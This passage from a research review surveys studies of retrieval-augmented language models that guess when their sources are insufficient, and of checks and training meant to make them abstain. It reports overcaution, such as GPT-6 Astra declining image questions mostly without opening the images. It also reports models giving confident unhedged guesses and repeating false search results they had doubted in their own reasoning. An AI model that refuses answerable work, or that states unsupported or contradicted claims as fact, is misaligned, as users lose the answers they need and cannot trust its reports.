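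Still, retrieval is partly meant to make models abstain less, and this does harm only if the extra answers are wrong. Joren and colleagues give a full breakdown for two small models on Musique and HotPotQA, two similar sets of multi-step questions.

| Model and question set | Documents | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | No | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% |
| | Yes | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
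| Llama 3.1 8B, HotPotQA | No | 18.8% | 57.0% | 24.2% |
| | Yes | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Adding documents increased wrong answers only for Llama on Musique, where they rose by 6 percentage points while correct answers rose by 16.8. The documents were clearly useful overall. The problem was concentrated in questions whose documents were insufficient, where the larger models also gave many wrong answers when they should have declined.

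Retrieval had the opposite effect in *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which included questions that no system could have answered. The study used pages from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* as they stood on 31 March 2025. It had 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later, and 700 with answers in the old pages. *DeclineCraft* tested 27 models on all 1,000 questions, running some with their step-by-step "thinking" mode both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations.

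Without documents, the models reported lacking the answer to only 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average. With five fetched passages, the figure rose to 56.4%. One question was about how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. The fetched passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. The absence of copper from the list apparently made the gap easier to detect.

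The two results are compatible. Joren and colleagues counted refusals across questions that all had answers, many of them in the documents, while Thakur and colleagues counted only refusals of unanswerable questions. The starting refusal rates also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, so its rate could only fall, whereas the models in the *Minecraft* test started with rates low enough to rise substantially.

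More retrieval undid some of the benefit. When models could request up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than one point. Fetching ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention. Combining two standard improvements, rewriting the search query and re-ranking the results, lowered it in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested with them. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after the first search, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

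This resembles what Belem and colleagues saw when they added documents. It is a problem for summarizers that use query fan-out, because every extra search can bring in something nearly relevant. But Thakur and colleagues can't say which part of the repeated searching is responsible. Between rounds, they prompted models to judge whether the passages were enough to answer, but not whether they should answer at all.

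### Correct answers from insufficient context

A system that refused whenever its context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. In tests by Joren and colleagues, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context.

Models probably fill gaps mostly from parametric knowledge, since they could answer many of the questions without documents. They could answer others only with the help of incomplete documents. One question asked which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to recall the role. Another context described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and stated that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

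Some correct answers were lucky guesses, since a model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, or on which of two bands has more members. A few questions were ambiguous, and the model happened to choose the intended reading. Others required it to cross-reference long lists of events and winners. The remaining cases were measurement errors. The automatic rater that judged whether the sources were sufficient agreed with human labels on 93% of a difficult set of 115 examples, and the program that marked the answers also made mistakes.

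A well-known fact recalled from memory is usually safe, but a model that gets a yes-or-no question right by guessing will get similar questions wrong about half the time. Neither answer is backed by a source, so a reader can't confirm it by following the summary's links. That matters more for a news or research summary than for a quiz, where only the answer counts.

### True passages that are too vague

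Documents that contain only part of an answer are especially risky. The medical database PrimeKG lists *Klebsiella* pneumonia as a disease the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats, but a reference page on the drug stated only that it treats pneumonia. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) gave that page to five models and asked which disease the drug treats. All five named a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of declining to answer.

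CLADE stands for Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence. To measure the effect, Rayeed and colleagues sorted pages about drugs into three groups. A "named" page mentions the exact disease that is the correct answer. A "family-only" page mentions only a broader category, such as pneumonia. A "silent" page discusses the drug but mentions neither. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The main analysis uses 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right answer, so knowing the family did little to narrow the choice.

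Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, declined on 45% to 84% of the silent pages but on only 18% to 55% of the family-only pages. Part of this gap exists because the groups contain different questions. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also asked every question without a page, and measured how much the page changed the rate of declining:

Δ = (change with family-only pages) − (change with silent pages) = 14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 percentage points

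Both kinds of page made the models more cautious than no page did, but family-only pages had only about half the effect. The additional answers were wrong slightly more often than right. When the models chose to answer, they were right 84% to 95% of the time with named pages and 45% to 59% of the time with family-only pages. The models had no special knowledge to justify the guesses. In a separate test without pages, Qwen2.5-7B was about as likely to know facts from the family-only group as facts from the silent group.

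Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect in the main comparison (−1.1 points), but it did show one in a second, better test. Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 questions whose pages named the disease and, keeping the question and options the same, edited the pages in two ways. They either replaced the disease's name with that of its family or deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the deletion. All three models showed this pattern, including Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained 70.0% of the time with the deletion and 43.8% with the family name.

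For families with up to 20 members, a family-only page lowered abstention by about 17 or 18 points relative to a silent one. For larger families, the difference was 6.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A short list of candidates may make a question look answerable. Rayeed and colleagues repeated the experiment with ecological facts, such as which species eats which, and pages that gave only a genus or family. Abstention fell by a similar 14.3 points, and only 22% to 28% of the answers to family-only questions were right, barely better than picking one of the five species at random.

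All the models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, and the multiple-choice format may have encouraged guessing by displaying specific diseases. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model produced the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family. Between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers gave the family instead. A summary should often do the same, since "moxifloxacin treats pneumonia" is true and the page supports it.

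A model is therefore most likely to fill a gap when its sources cover the topic in less detail than the request demands. If an article reports that the Tarn Bridge will reopen "in early June", a summarizer can repeat the phrase. But if a user asks for the exact day, or a template has a box for the date, the model may pick one. It would be more likely to stop if the article didn't mention the reopening.

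### What has changed in newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are one or two years old, and newer models might fill gaps less often. The standard test of this is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. The benchmark pairs these with answerable questions so that a model can't do well by declining everything (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026).

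Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater size did little to help them abstain. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models on flawed source texts and found that neither size nor longer reasoning improved decisions about when to refuse. Even leading models decided correctly less than half the time when they had several documents.

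The *Minecraft* test extends this evidence to 2026, with model families such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and its ability to recognise an unanswerable question. Thirteen of the models let users turn thinking on and off, which isolates its effect better than comparing two different models. Without documents, thinking lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13, by an average of 14 points, and raised it in none. With documents, the effect varied by model.

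Models that thought before answering often gave a denial instead of saying "I don't know." Qwen3 32B reasoned that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. Gemini made a similar mistake when it told Finnish users that no astronauts had been stuck in space. Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as abstention. Their findings about thinking and release dates change under a looser rule that does count them. The stricter rule makes more sense for a news summarizer because its users often ask about things newer than its sources.

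Models also guess when the question itself lacks necessary information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version, without any documents. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

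The wording gave readers little warning. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions noted that something was missing or said which person or thing the model had assumed the user meant.

The newest models seem considerably better at recognizing when they lack the evidence to answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any of them. This is the correct answer to 12 questions. Each model attempted those 12 three times, and ten models answered correctly in at least 30 of their 36 runs. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, did so in only five.

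Some of the successful models, however, also declined when the evidence was available. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs where it should have, but also in 38.8% of runs that required it to recognise something in the images, mostly without opening one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did much better, abstaining in 35 of the 36 runs and in fewer than 5% of the recognition runs. Twelve questions about satellite images are limited evidence about news summaries, but they show that current models can stop reliably when explicitly given the option, and that some now stop too soon.

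### Grading that rewards guesses

The best-known explanation for gap-filling concerns how developers grade their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, divides the problem into two stages.

In the first stage, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then show that

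err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the rate at which the model generates false statements, and *err_iiv* is the rate at which the classifier mislabels statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. If a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, the classifier can only guess, so the model must make errors too. |V|/|E| is tiny in this case because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A related result ties the error rate to the share of facts that occur only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

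This explains why a model can produce plausible false statements, but not why it does so instead of declining to answer. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to the second stage, in which developers refine the model and compare it with others on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores an average of *p* points by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing scores higher unless *p* is zero.

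Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit, which rewards models for guessing. They recommend that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the same scoring applies when the search finds nothing useful. NewsGuard's current audits create a similar incentive for chatbots by counting refusals as failures.

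The arithmetic is correct, and the audit shows that the incentive exists. But the evidence still lacks an experiment that trains otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compares how often they guess. The argument also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came out within weeks of each other and competed on much the same benchmarks, yet in the test by Joren and colleagues, Claude declined to answer more than twice as often as GPT-4o when neither had documents. Developers evidently have some freedom to resist the incentive. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

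### Training without refusals

Direct experimental evidence supports a simpler explanation, that models rarely see refusals in the examples they learn from. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, each paired with documents and followed by the correct answer. Many of these questions lacked sufficient context, so the models were learning to answer anyway.

Before the answers-only training, Mistral declined 11.8% of the Musique questions when given documents. Afterwards it declined none, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%. Llama declined 31.4% after the training, down from 53.6%, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 39.4%. Joren and colleagues then replaced the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of the training examples. Models trained on these examples declined a little more often than those trained only on answers, but less often than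 the original models.

The experiment used small models and brief training, and both models also answered more Musique questions correctly after learning from answers alone. Still, it directly tested the effect of changing the training examples, which the argument from grading doesn't do. Training can also teach models to decline, although the specially trained models in the *Minecraft* test declined many questions they could have answered.

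People's preferences may add to the problem. After the first stage of training, developers often ask human raters to compare answers, then reward the model for producing the kind the raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a research review, argues that raters often favour fluent, confident answers over hesitant ones and that models learn to provide them. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happens in the same stage of training.

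### Prompts that expect an answer

The instruction "Summarize what these articles say about the cost of repairs" presupposes that the articles discuss that cost. A model that follows instructions closely may therefore write a summary even when they don't. This can't be the whole explanation, because Belem and colleagues told their models exactly what to write if they found nothing, and several did not follow that instruction.

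Still, small changes in a request can produce padding. In an early version of their experiment, Belem and colleagues asked for summaries of no more than 300 words. Models treated the limit as a target and often wrote more than the relevant facts required, by as much as 200 words. The summaries were 50 to 150 words shorter when the researchers asked only for a "concise and clear" summary. Any summarizer that has to fill a fixed space on a results page could have the same problem.

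Telling a model to be careful also makes it abstain more often, even when the source contains the answer. Rayeed and colleagues added an instruction to choose "Not enough information to tell" if a page gave only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on pages that gave only the family, as intended. But it also rose by 14.0 points on pages that lacked the information entirely and by 9.1 points on pages that contained the exact answer, which reduced correct answers there by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more reluctant to answer in general without helping them tell a vague page from a precise one.

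These experiments are direct evidence that wording affects how much a model writes and how often it declines. None of them compares a request that presupposes an answer with a neutral request for the same facts, which would be the obvious test of this explanation.

### Doubts that don't reach the reader

A model may also have information about the gap and fail to use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that large reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Similarly, when Lily Ray questioned chatbots about the invented core updates, they often recognised the error immediately.

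Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, provide more recent evidence, although their experiment involves false sources, not missing ones. They replaced correct facts in search results with plausible wrong ones, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. On average, 14 models repeated the false fact in 68.0% of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated it in 56.4% of cases. In their written reasoning, some models questioned the search result, and some stated the right answer, before giving the user the wrong one. The models rarely mentioned the conflict.

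Some deference to search results is reasonable because a model's memory may be out of date. But a model that detects a conflict could at least report it. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so these traces show that the doubt appeared in the text, but not why it had so little influence.

Another possibility is that a model answers when a subject seems familiar, even if it lacks the particular fact. The results of Rayeed and colleagues fit this idea, since the name of a disease family was enough to encourage guesses. *PhantomBench* (2026) also fits. It tested models on concepts that don't exist and found that a model's behaviour on them is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. But both studies observed only what models wrote, and neither identified a signal of familiarity inside a model or changed one to see whether the guessing stopped, so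 the idea remains a reasonable guess.

If models do have useful signals for when to refuse, a single measure of confidence may not capture them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates whether an answer is likely to be wrong from whether anyone should attempt one, and finds that the two require different signals. A system that refuses only when its confidence is low could therefore catch some unreliable answers to answerable questions but still reply confidently to a question that has no answer.

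## How can a system check whether its sources are sufficient?

Because language models often keep writing when they should stop, designers can build checks into the system around the model. The table lists five, in the order a system would run them.

| Check | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-result rule | The list of search results | A refusal if the list is empty | The search returns something irrelevant, so the rule doesn't apply. |
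| Relevance cut-off | The question and a score for each passage | The passages that score above a set value | A passage on the right topic gets through without containing the answer. |
| Sufficiency rating | The question and all the passages | "Sufficient" or "insufficient" | Passages that nearly answer the question get through. |
| Claim-by-claim support check | The draft and the passages | A verdict on each claim | The check rejects a claim that the sources support only indirectly. |
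| Another round of search | The question, the passages and the gap in them | New passages, or a refusal after the last round | The new passages are close to the subject, and the model answers from them. |

Researchers have mostly tested these checks one at a time, so it is hard to know how well the whole sequence would work.

### Empty results and weak matches

Refusing when a search returns nothing leads to few mistakes, but this rule rarely applies. Many search systems convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. These systems return passages even when the collection has nothing on the subject, because some passage is always the closest.

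Irrelevant passages do less harm than nearly relevant ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, judged claims against small collections of Wikipedia sentences. For 65 claims, the correct verdict was "not enough information". The system made only one error on the 39 claims whose collections had nothing on the subject, even though the search could still return unrelated sentences. It made 15 errors on the other 26, whose collections had sentences about a closely related claim.

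A relevance cut-off would remove the unrelated sentences but probably not the closely related ones. It also needs a score from a model that reads the question and the passage together. Some systems combine keyword search with vector search by adding up 1/(60 + *r*) for each passage, where *r* is its position in each list, starting from 0. A passage at the top of both lists scores 2/60 however little it has to do with the question, so a cut-off on this score can't detect that every result is irrelevant.

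A strict cut-off can also discard a passage that is needed for the answer. In an example from Pavlíček and colleagues, three passages together establish the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so it could easily fall below the cut-off.

### Rating sufficiency before writing

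A sufficiency rater is a model that reads the question and the passages and judges whether the passages are sufficient before the system writes anything. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition of sufficient context and one worked example, then compared its labels with human labels on 115 cases. They made the cases difficult by adding closely related text to contexts that lacked the answer. The table compares this rater with four others. Its last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, which imply that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 were insufficient.

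| Rater | Needs the right answer? | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts passed | Sufficient contexts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 of 53 | 4 of 62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 of 53 | 8 of 62 |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 10 of 53 | 4 of 62 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 of 53 | 17 of 62 |
| Search for the right answer in the text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 of 53 | 15 of 62 |

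The last two methods are useful only for comparison, since a working summarizer doesn't have the right answer in advance.

With 115 cases, the best rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%, and its lead over FLAMe is six cases. The more dangerous error for a summarizer is passing an insufficient context, and the rate of that error is even less certain, since 4 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 18%. The test does show that a general-purpose model can do this job far better than chance without knowing the answer, but it is too small to rank similar raters or predict how often a product would fail.

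The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many questions have insufficient sources. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions do and that the rater's error rates stay the same. The rater would correctly stop about 92 of those 100, but it would also stop about 58 of the 900 that the system could have answered, so more than a third of its refusals would be mistakes.

FLAMe's errors may be partly due to its short input limit. To fit within it, Joren and colleagues split the passages into chunks and counted the whole context as sufficient if any chunk was. This saves money, but a rater that judges each chunk separately misses links and contradictions between chunks.

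All 115 cases were questions with short answers. Joren and colleagues point out that a request to summarize the reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca is different. The sources might contain plenty of hotel reviews but not the hotels' star ratings, and a rater would need to check for both. They also advise against refusing on the rater's label alone, because doing so would withhold many correct answers. Their own system combines the label with the model's confidence.

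### Checking each claim after writing

An advantage of running a check after the model has written a draft is that the claims needing support are already known. SURE-RAG, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in May 2026, works in four steps.

1. It splits the draft into claims.
2. A small language model reads each claim alongside each passage and estimates how likely the passage is to support the claim, refute it or do neither.
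3. The system summarizes these estimates for the whole set of passages. It records whether the claims have support, how strong the best support and the best refutation are, and how far the passages disagree. It can also include how uncertain the search was.
4. A simple statistical model turns these figures into one label for the answer.

The label is "supported" if the passages establish the answer's central facts, and "refuted" if they contradict at least one of them. "Insufficient" covers all other cases, including a missing link and an unresolved conflict. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and a score *s* is high enough:

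*s* = P(supported) − β*u*

Here *u* measures uncertainty and β sets how heavily it counts. The system declines to answer in both of the other cases, but distinguishing them is still useful because a refuted draft may only need a correction, while one with insufficient support needs better sources.

Step 3 is the main novelty. Simpler systems use only the strongest passage or average the scores, and an average can hide a clear refutation when most passages are neutral.

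Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,026 examples based on 900 questions from HotpotQA. In some versions they removed a necessary fact or left only related or irrelevant passages. In others they kept the passages but changed the answer to one the passages contradicted. They measured performance with F1, averaged over the three labels. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

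| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Strongest passage only | 0.59 |
| Average over passages | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 examples) | 0.73 |
| One model reading all passages together | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.90 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.91 |

This is good evidence for judging the passages as a set, but weaker evidence for SURE-RAG in particular, since a simpler model that read all the passages together did almost as well. SURE-RAG also used search scores that came from how the researchers built the benchmark. Without these scores, its F1 fell to 0.84, below the simpler model's. Its remaining advantage is that a designer can inspect the figures behind each decision.

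SURE-RAG did badly on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers labeled faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Its F1 for detecting unfaithful answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. HaluBench measures something different from the test that used short answers with one fact removed, because its answers are longer and it doesn't separate refuted answers from insufficiently supported ones. Still, real summaries are more like the answers in HaluBench.

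Artificially damaged sources can also make a check look better than it is. In a pilot with scientific claims, Qiu and colleagues found that a classifier using only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as their real method, apparently because it had learned to detect traces of their edits. They treated the pilot as a warning and left it out of their main results. Word overlap was much less useful in the HotpotQA test, where its F1 for the "insufficient" label was 0.51, below the 0.55 for labeling every case insufficient.

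### Bad searches and bad judgements

When a check reports insufficient evidence, the search may have failed, or the model may have misjudged good passages. Better searching fixes only the first problem. Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two by tracking the known evidence for each claim through the system. They used 193 Wikipedia-based claims from the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 test sets and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC.

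The first test made searching easy by using small collections built around the known evidence. For 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, a single search retrieved all of it. The system still got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, including 56 for which the model had the complete evidence.

The most common mistake was a needless "not enough information". The system gave this verdict on 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the model had all the evidence. In 15 of the 33, the model itself gave this verdict. In the other 18, the model reached a different verdict, but an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information".

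Designers add rules so that every verdict rests on a passage. One rule allows a verdict of "supported" only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. Another requires a second check when a claim contains a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared". Together, the rules changed 24 verdicts across all 293 claims. Ten correct verdicts became wrong, five wrong ones became correct, and nine were wrong both before and after. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

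The reporting-verb rule caused most of the errors. It overturned ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. In the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", for example, the rule treated "states" as a verb.

Another failure involved the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday honours them, and the model's written reasoning correctly identified the claim as false, but its verdict was "supported". The rule changed this to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. This prevented a false statement but also discarded a correct conclusion. In all five cases of this kind, a rule that derived the verdict from the model's notes on the passages would have given the right answer.

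A support check can make a system refuse even when its sources are good. Designers can detect this only if they record each verdict before and after the check. The effect also varies by model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages, with three of the four rules in force, and the rules' effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15.

They then repeated the main test with the whole of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. Accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and failed searches became much more common. Of 90 errors on claims with known evidence, 37 involved a page that was missing from the collection and 28 involved evidence that the search did not find. Only 20 occurred when the model had all the known evidence. These counts don't prove what caused each error, since a different page might have contained the same facts.

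The larger collection also made it harder for the system to recognise insufficient evidence. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims that called for "not enough information", the system correctly gave that answer for 49 with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts had good support, so the drop may look worse than it is. Still, the drop fits the earlier finding that related text causes more trouble than no text.

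### Low scores for "not enough evidence"

In the AVeriTeC competition, teams build systems to check real-world claims against the web. A system must label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes the first round, in which 21 teams took part and the winner scored 63%. Most of the leading systems did much better on supported and refuted claims than on the other two kinds. In the second round, according to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

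That result is poor, but it may exaggerate the problem. The 2025 rules required systems to use open models and process each claim in under a minute. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a description of one entry, says the main score counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence also matches the reference evidence closely enough. If the organisers scored every verdict type this way, a system could correctly report a lack of evidence and still get no credit.

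The competition also gives teams little reason to work on these claims. In the sample of 100 that Pavlíček and colleagues drew, only seven were labeled "not enough evidence", while 66 were refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time despite missing all seven. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that when some verdicts are much more common than others, accuracy can differ by up to 20 points from an average that weights every verdict equally. Anyone choosing a sufficiency check should therefore ask for its score on insufficient cases separately.

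### When searching again helps

If a check finds a gap, the system can look for the missing fact before it refuses. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that does this. It labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and extracts the useful part. It then lists any missing or conflicting information and writes a new query to address it. The system also keeps a record of irrelevant documents so that it doesn't repeat unproductive searches. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient. If important gaps remain after the last round, it is supposed to abstain.

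With GPT-4.1-mini and up to five rounds, the share of correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 42% with ordinary retrieval to 61%. A sixth round added almost nothing. HotpotQA questions require several facts, so a first search can easily find one and miss another. But Dong and colleagues give no figures for how often the system abstained or how often it was right to, which a designer would most need to know about the last step.

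Searching more can make a system worse at declining questions it can't answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Some of these were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of "Georgia" that didn't specify the country or the American state. On average, search raised correct answers from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

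The average overstates the harm for most of the models because one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. If correct answers and correct refusals count equally, search was clearly worth having for these eight.

The number of searches also affects whether a system abstains correctly. When Xie and colleagues varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, the first search brought a large gain in correct answers. The gains ended at around seven searches, while correct abstention kept falling. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar fall when they allowed extra searches in their *Minecraft* test.

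Insufficient sources are hard to detect partly because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Xie and colleagues found that six models correctly abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved document indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the collection raised correct abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low.

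Including examples of good refusals in the prompt worked better. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, while correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%.

Another search is most useful when the missing fact is specific and somebody has probably published it, such as a bridge's reopening date. If the fact doesn't exist yet, further searching can only find related information that doesn't fill the gap.

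Even a well-aimed follow-up search may add little if the first search was thorough. Pavlíček and colleagues searched large collections, and their first search missed some evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims. Follow-up queries found the rest of the evidence for at most three claims in either Wikipedia set. On 714 new claims, an agent that chose its own searches made almost nine model calls per claim and was right 54.2% of the time. A single search with about one call per claim was right 55.7% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. Their first search considered 40 passages and re-ranked them, whereas Dong and colleagues' ordinary system took the top five documents, which may explain why extra rounds helped in Dong and colleagues' tests but not in theirs.

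### Training a model to stop

Developers can also train the model itself to recognise insufficient sources, but training it to answer "I don't know" on some examples works poorly. The models that Joren and colleagues trained this way still declined less often than the original models, and the choice of examples made little difference. On Musique, Llama 3.1 8B declined 37.2% of questions when the researchers chose the examples at random and 38.8% when they chose examples with insufficient context.

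The targeted version may have failed because its training examples were inconsistent. If the training questions resembled the test questions, about 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient context. Only 400 of these had "I don't know" as the answer, so roughly 700 still trained the model to answer without enough context.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) avoids this inconsistency. It ensures that the supporting passages are present for half of the training questions and replaces them with distracting passages for the other half. The distractors come from several search methods, so some are much closer to the subject than others.

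The model then learned by trial and error from a staged reward. It receives 0.5 points for using the required format and one more for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It can earn further points for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer, but only if the evidence is sufficient and the model recognises this, so a lucky guess from memory earns nothing extra. When evidence is lacking, the model may still offer an answer, but it must warn that the sources don't support it.

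On questions about research papers, this training raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B handled correctly from 42% to 75%, while correct answers to answerable questions fell from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA, both figures improved. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused so often that it answered only 27% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly. Training raised this to 89% but lowered its correct refusals from 89% to 45%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so modest differences could be due to chance, and they tested only small models.

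Regime Boundary Alignment, from September 2026, makes the contrast in the training data sharper. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, gave the model three versions of the sources for each question. C⁺ has only the supporting documents, C± adds misleading ones, and C⁰ has only the misleading ones. The model learned to give the correct answer *g* in the first two cases and a fixed refusal *a₀* in the third. Training minimises

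*L* = ℓ(*g*; C⁺) + α·ℓ(*g*; C±) + γ·ℓ(*a₀*; C⁰)

where ℓ is large when the model considers the desired reply unlikely, and α and γ set the weight of each part. Without the last term, nothing in the training tells the model what to do when support is missing.

Qwen3-8B answered every unsupported question when trained without the last term and none when trained with it, while its accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.1%. Two other small models showed the same change. The close match between the versions was essential. When Li and colleagues taught the refusal with documents from unrelated questions instead, the model still answered 66.6% of the unsupported questions.

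The training did not carry over to subtler gaps. When the sources included one of the necessary documents but not the rest, the model answered 83% of the time. It had learned to notice when the supporting documents were absent, but not to judge whether the ones it had were enough. The C± examples could also cause problems for a news summarizer. They reward a model for choosing the correct answer when sources disagree, in cases where the researchers know which source is right. If the council and the builder give different dates for the Tarn Bridge, a model trained this way might pick one when it should report both.

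### What gets through

These methods are best at catching missing text. If no fetched page mentions the Tarn Bridge, even a small model will usually flag the question as unanswerable. Four articles about the crack that closed the bridge are a harder case, but a good rater should notice that none gives a reopening date. The checks become unreliable when the evidence is partial. For example, they may accept an article that gives the cost of materials as sufficient to answer a question about the total cost of repairs.

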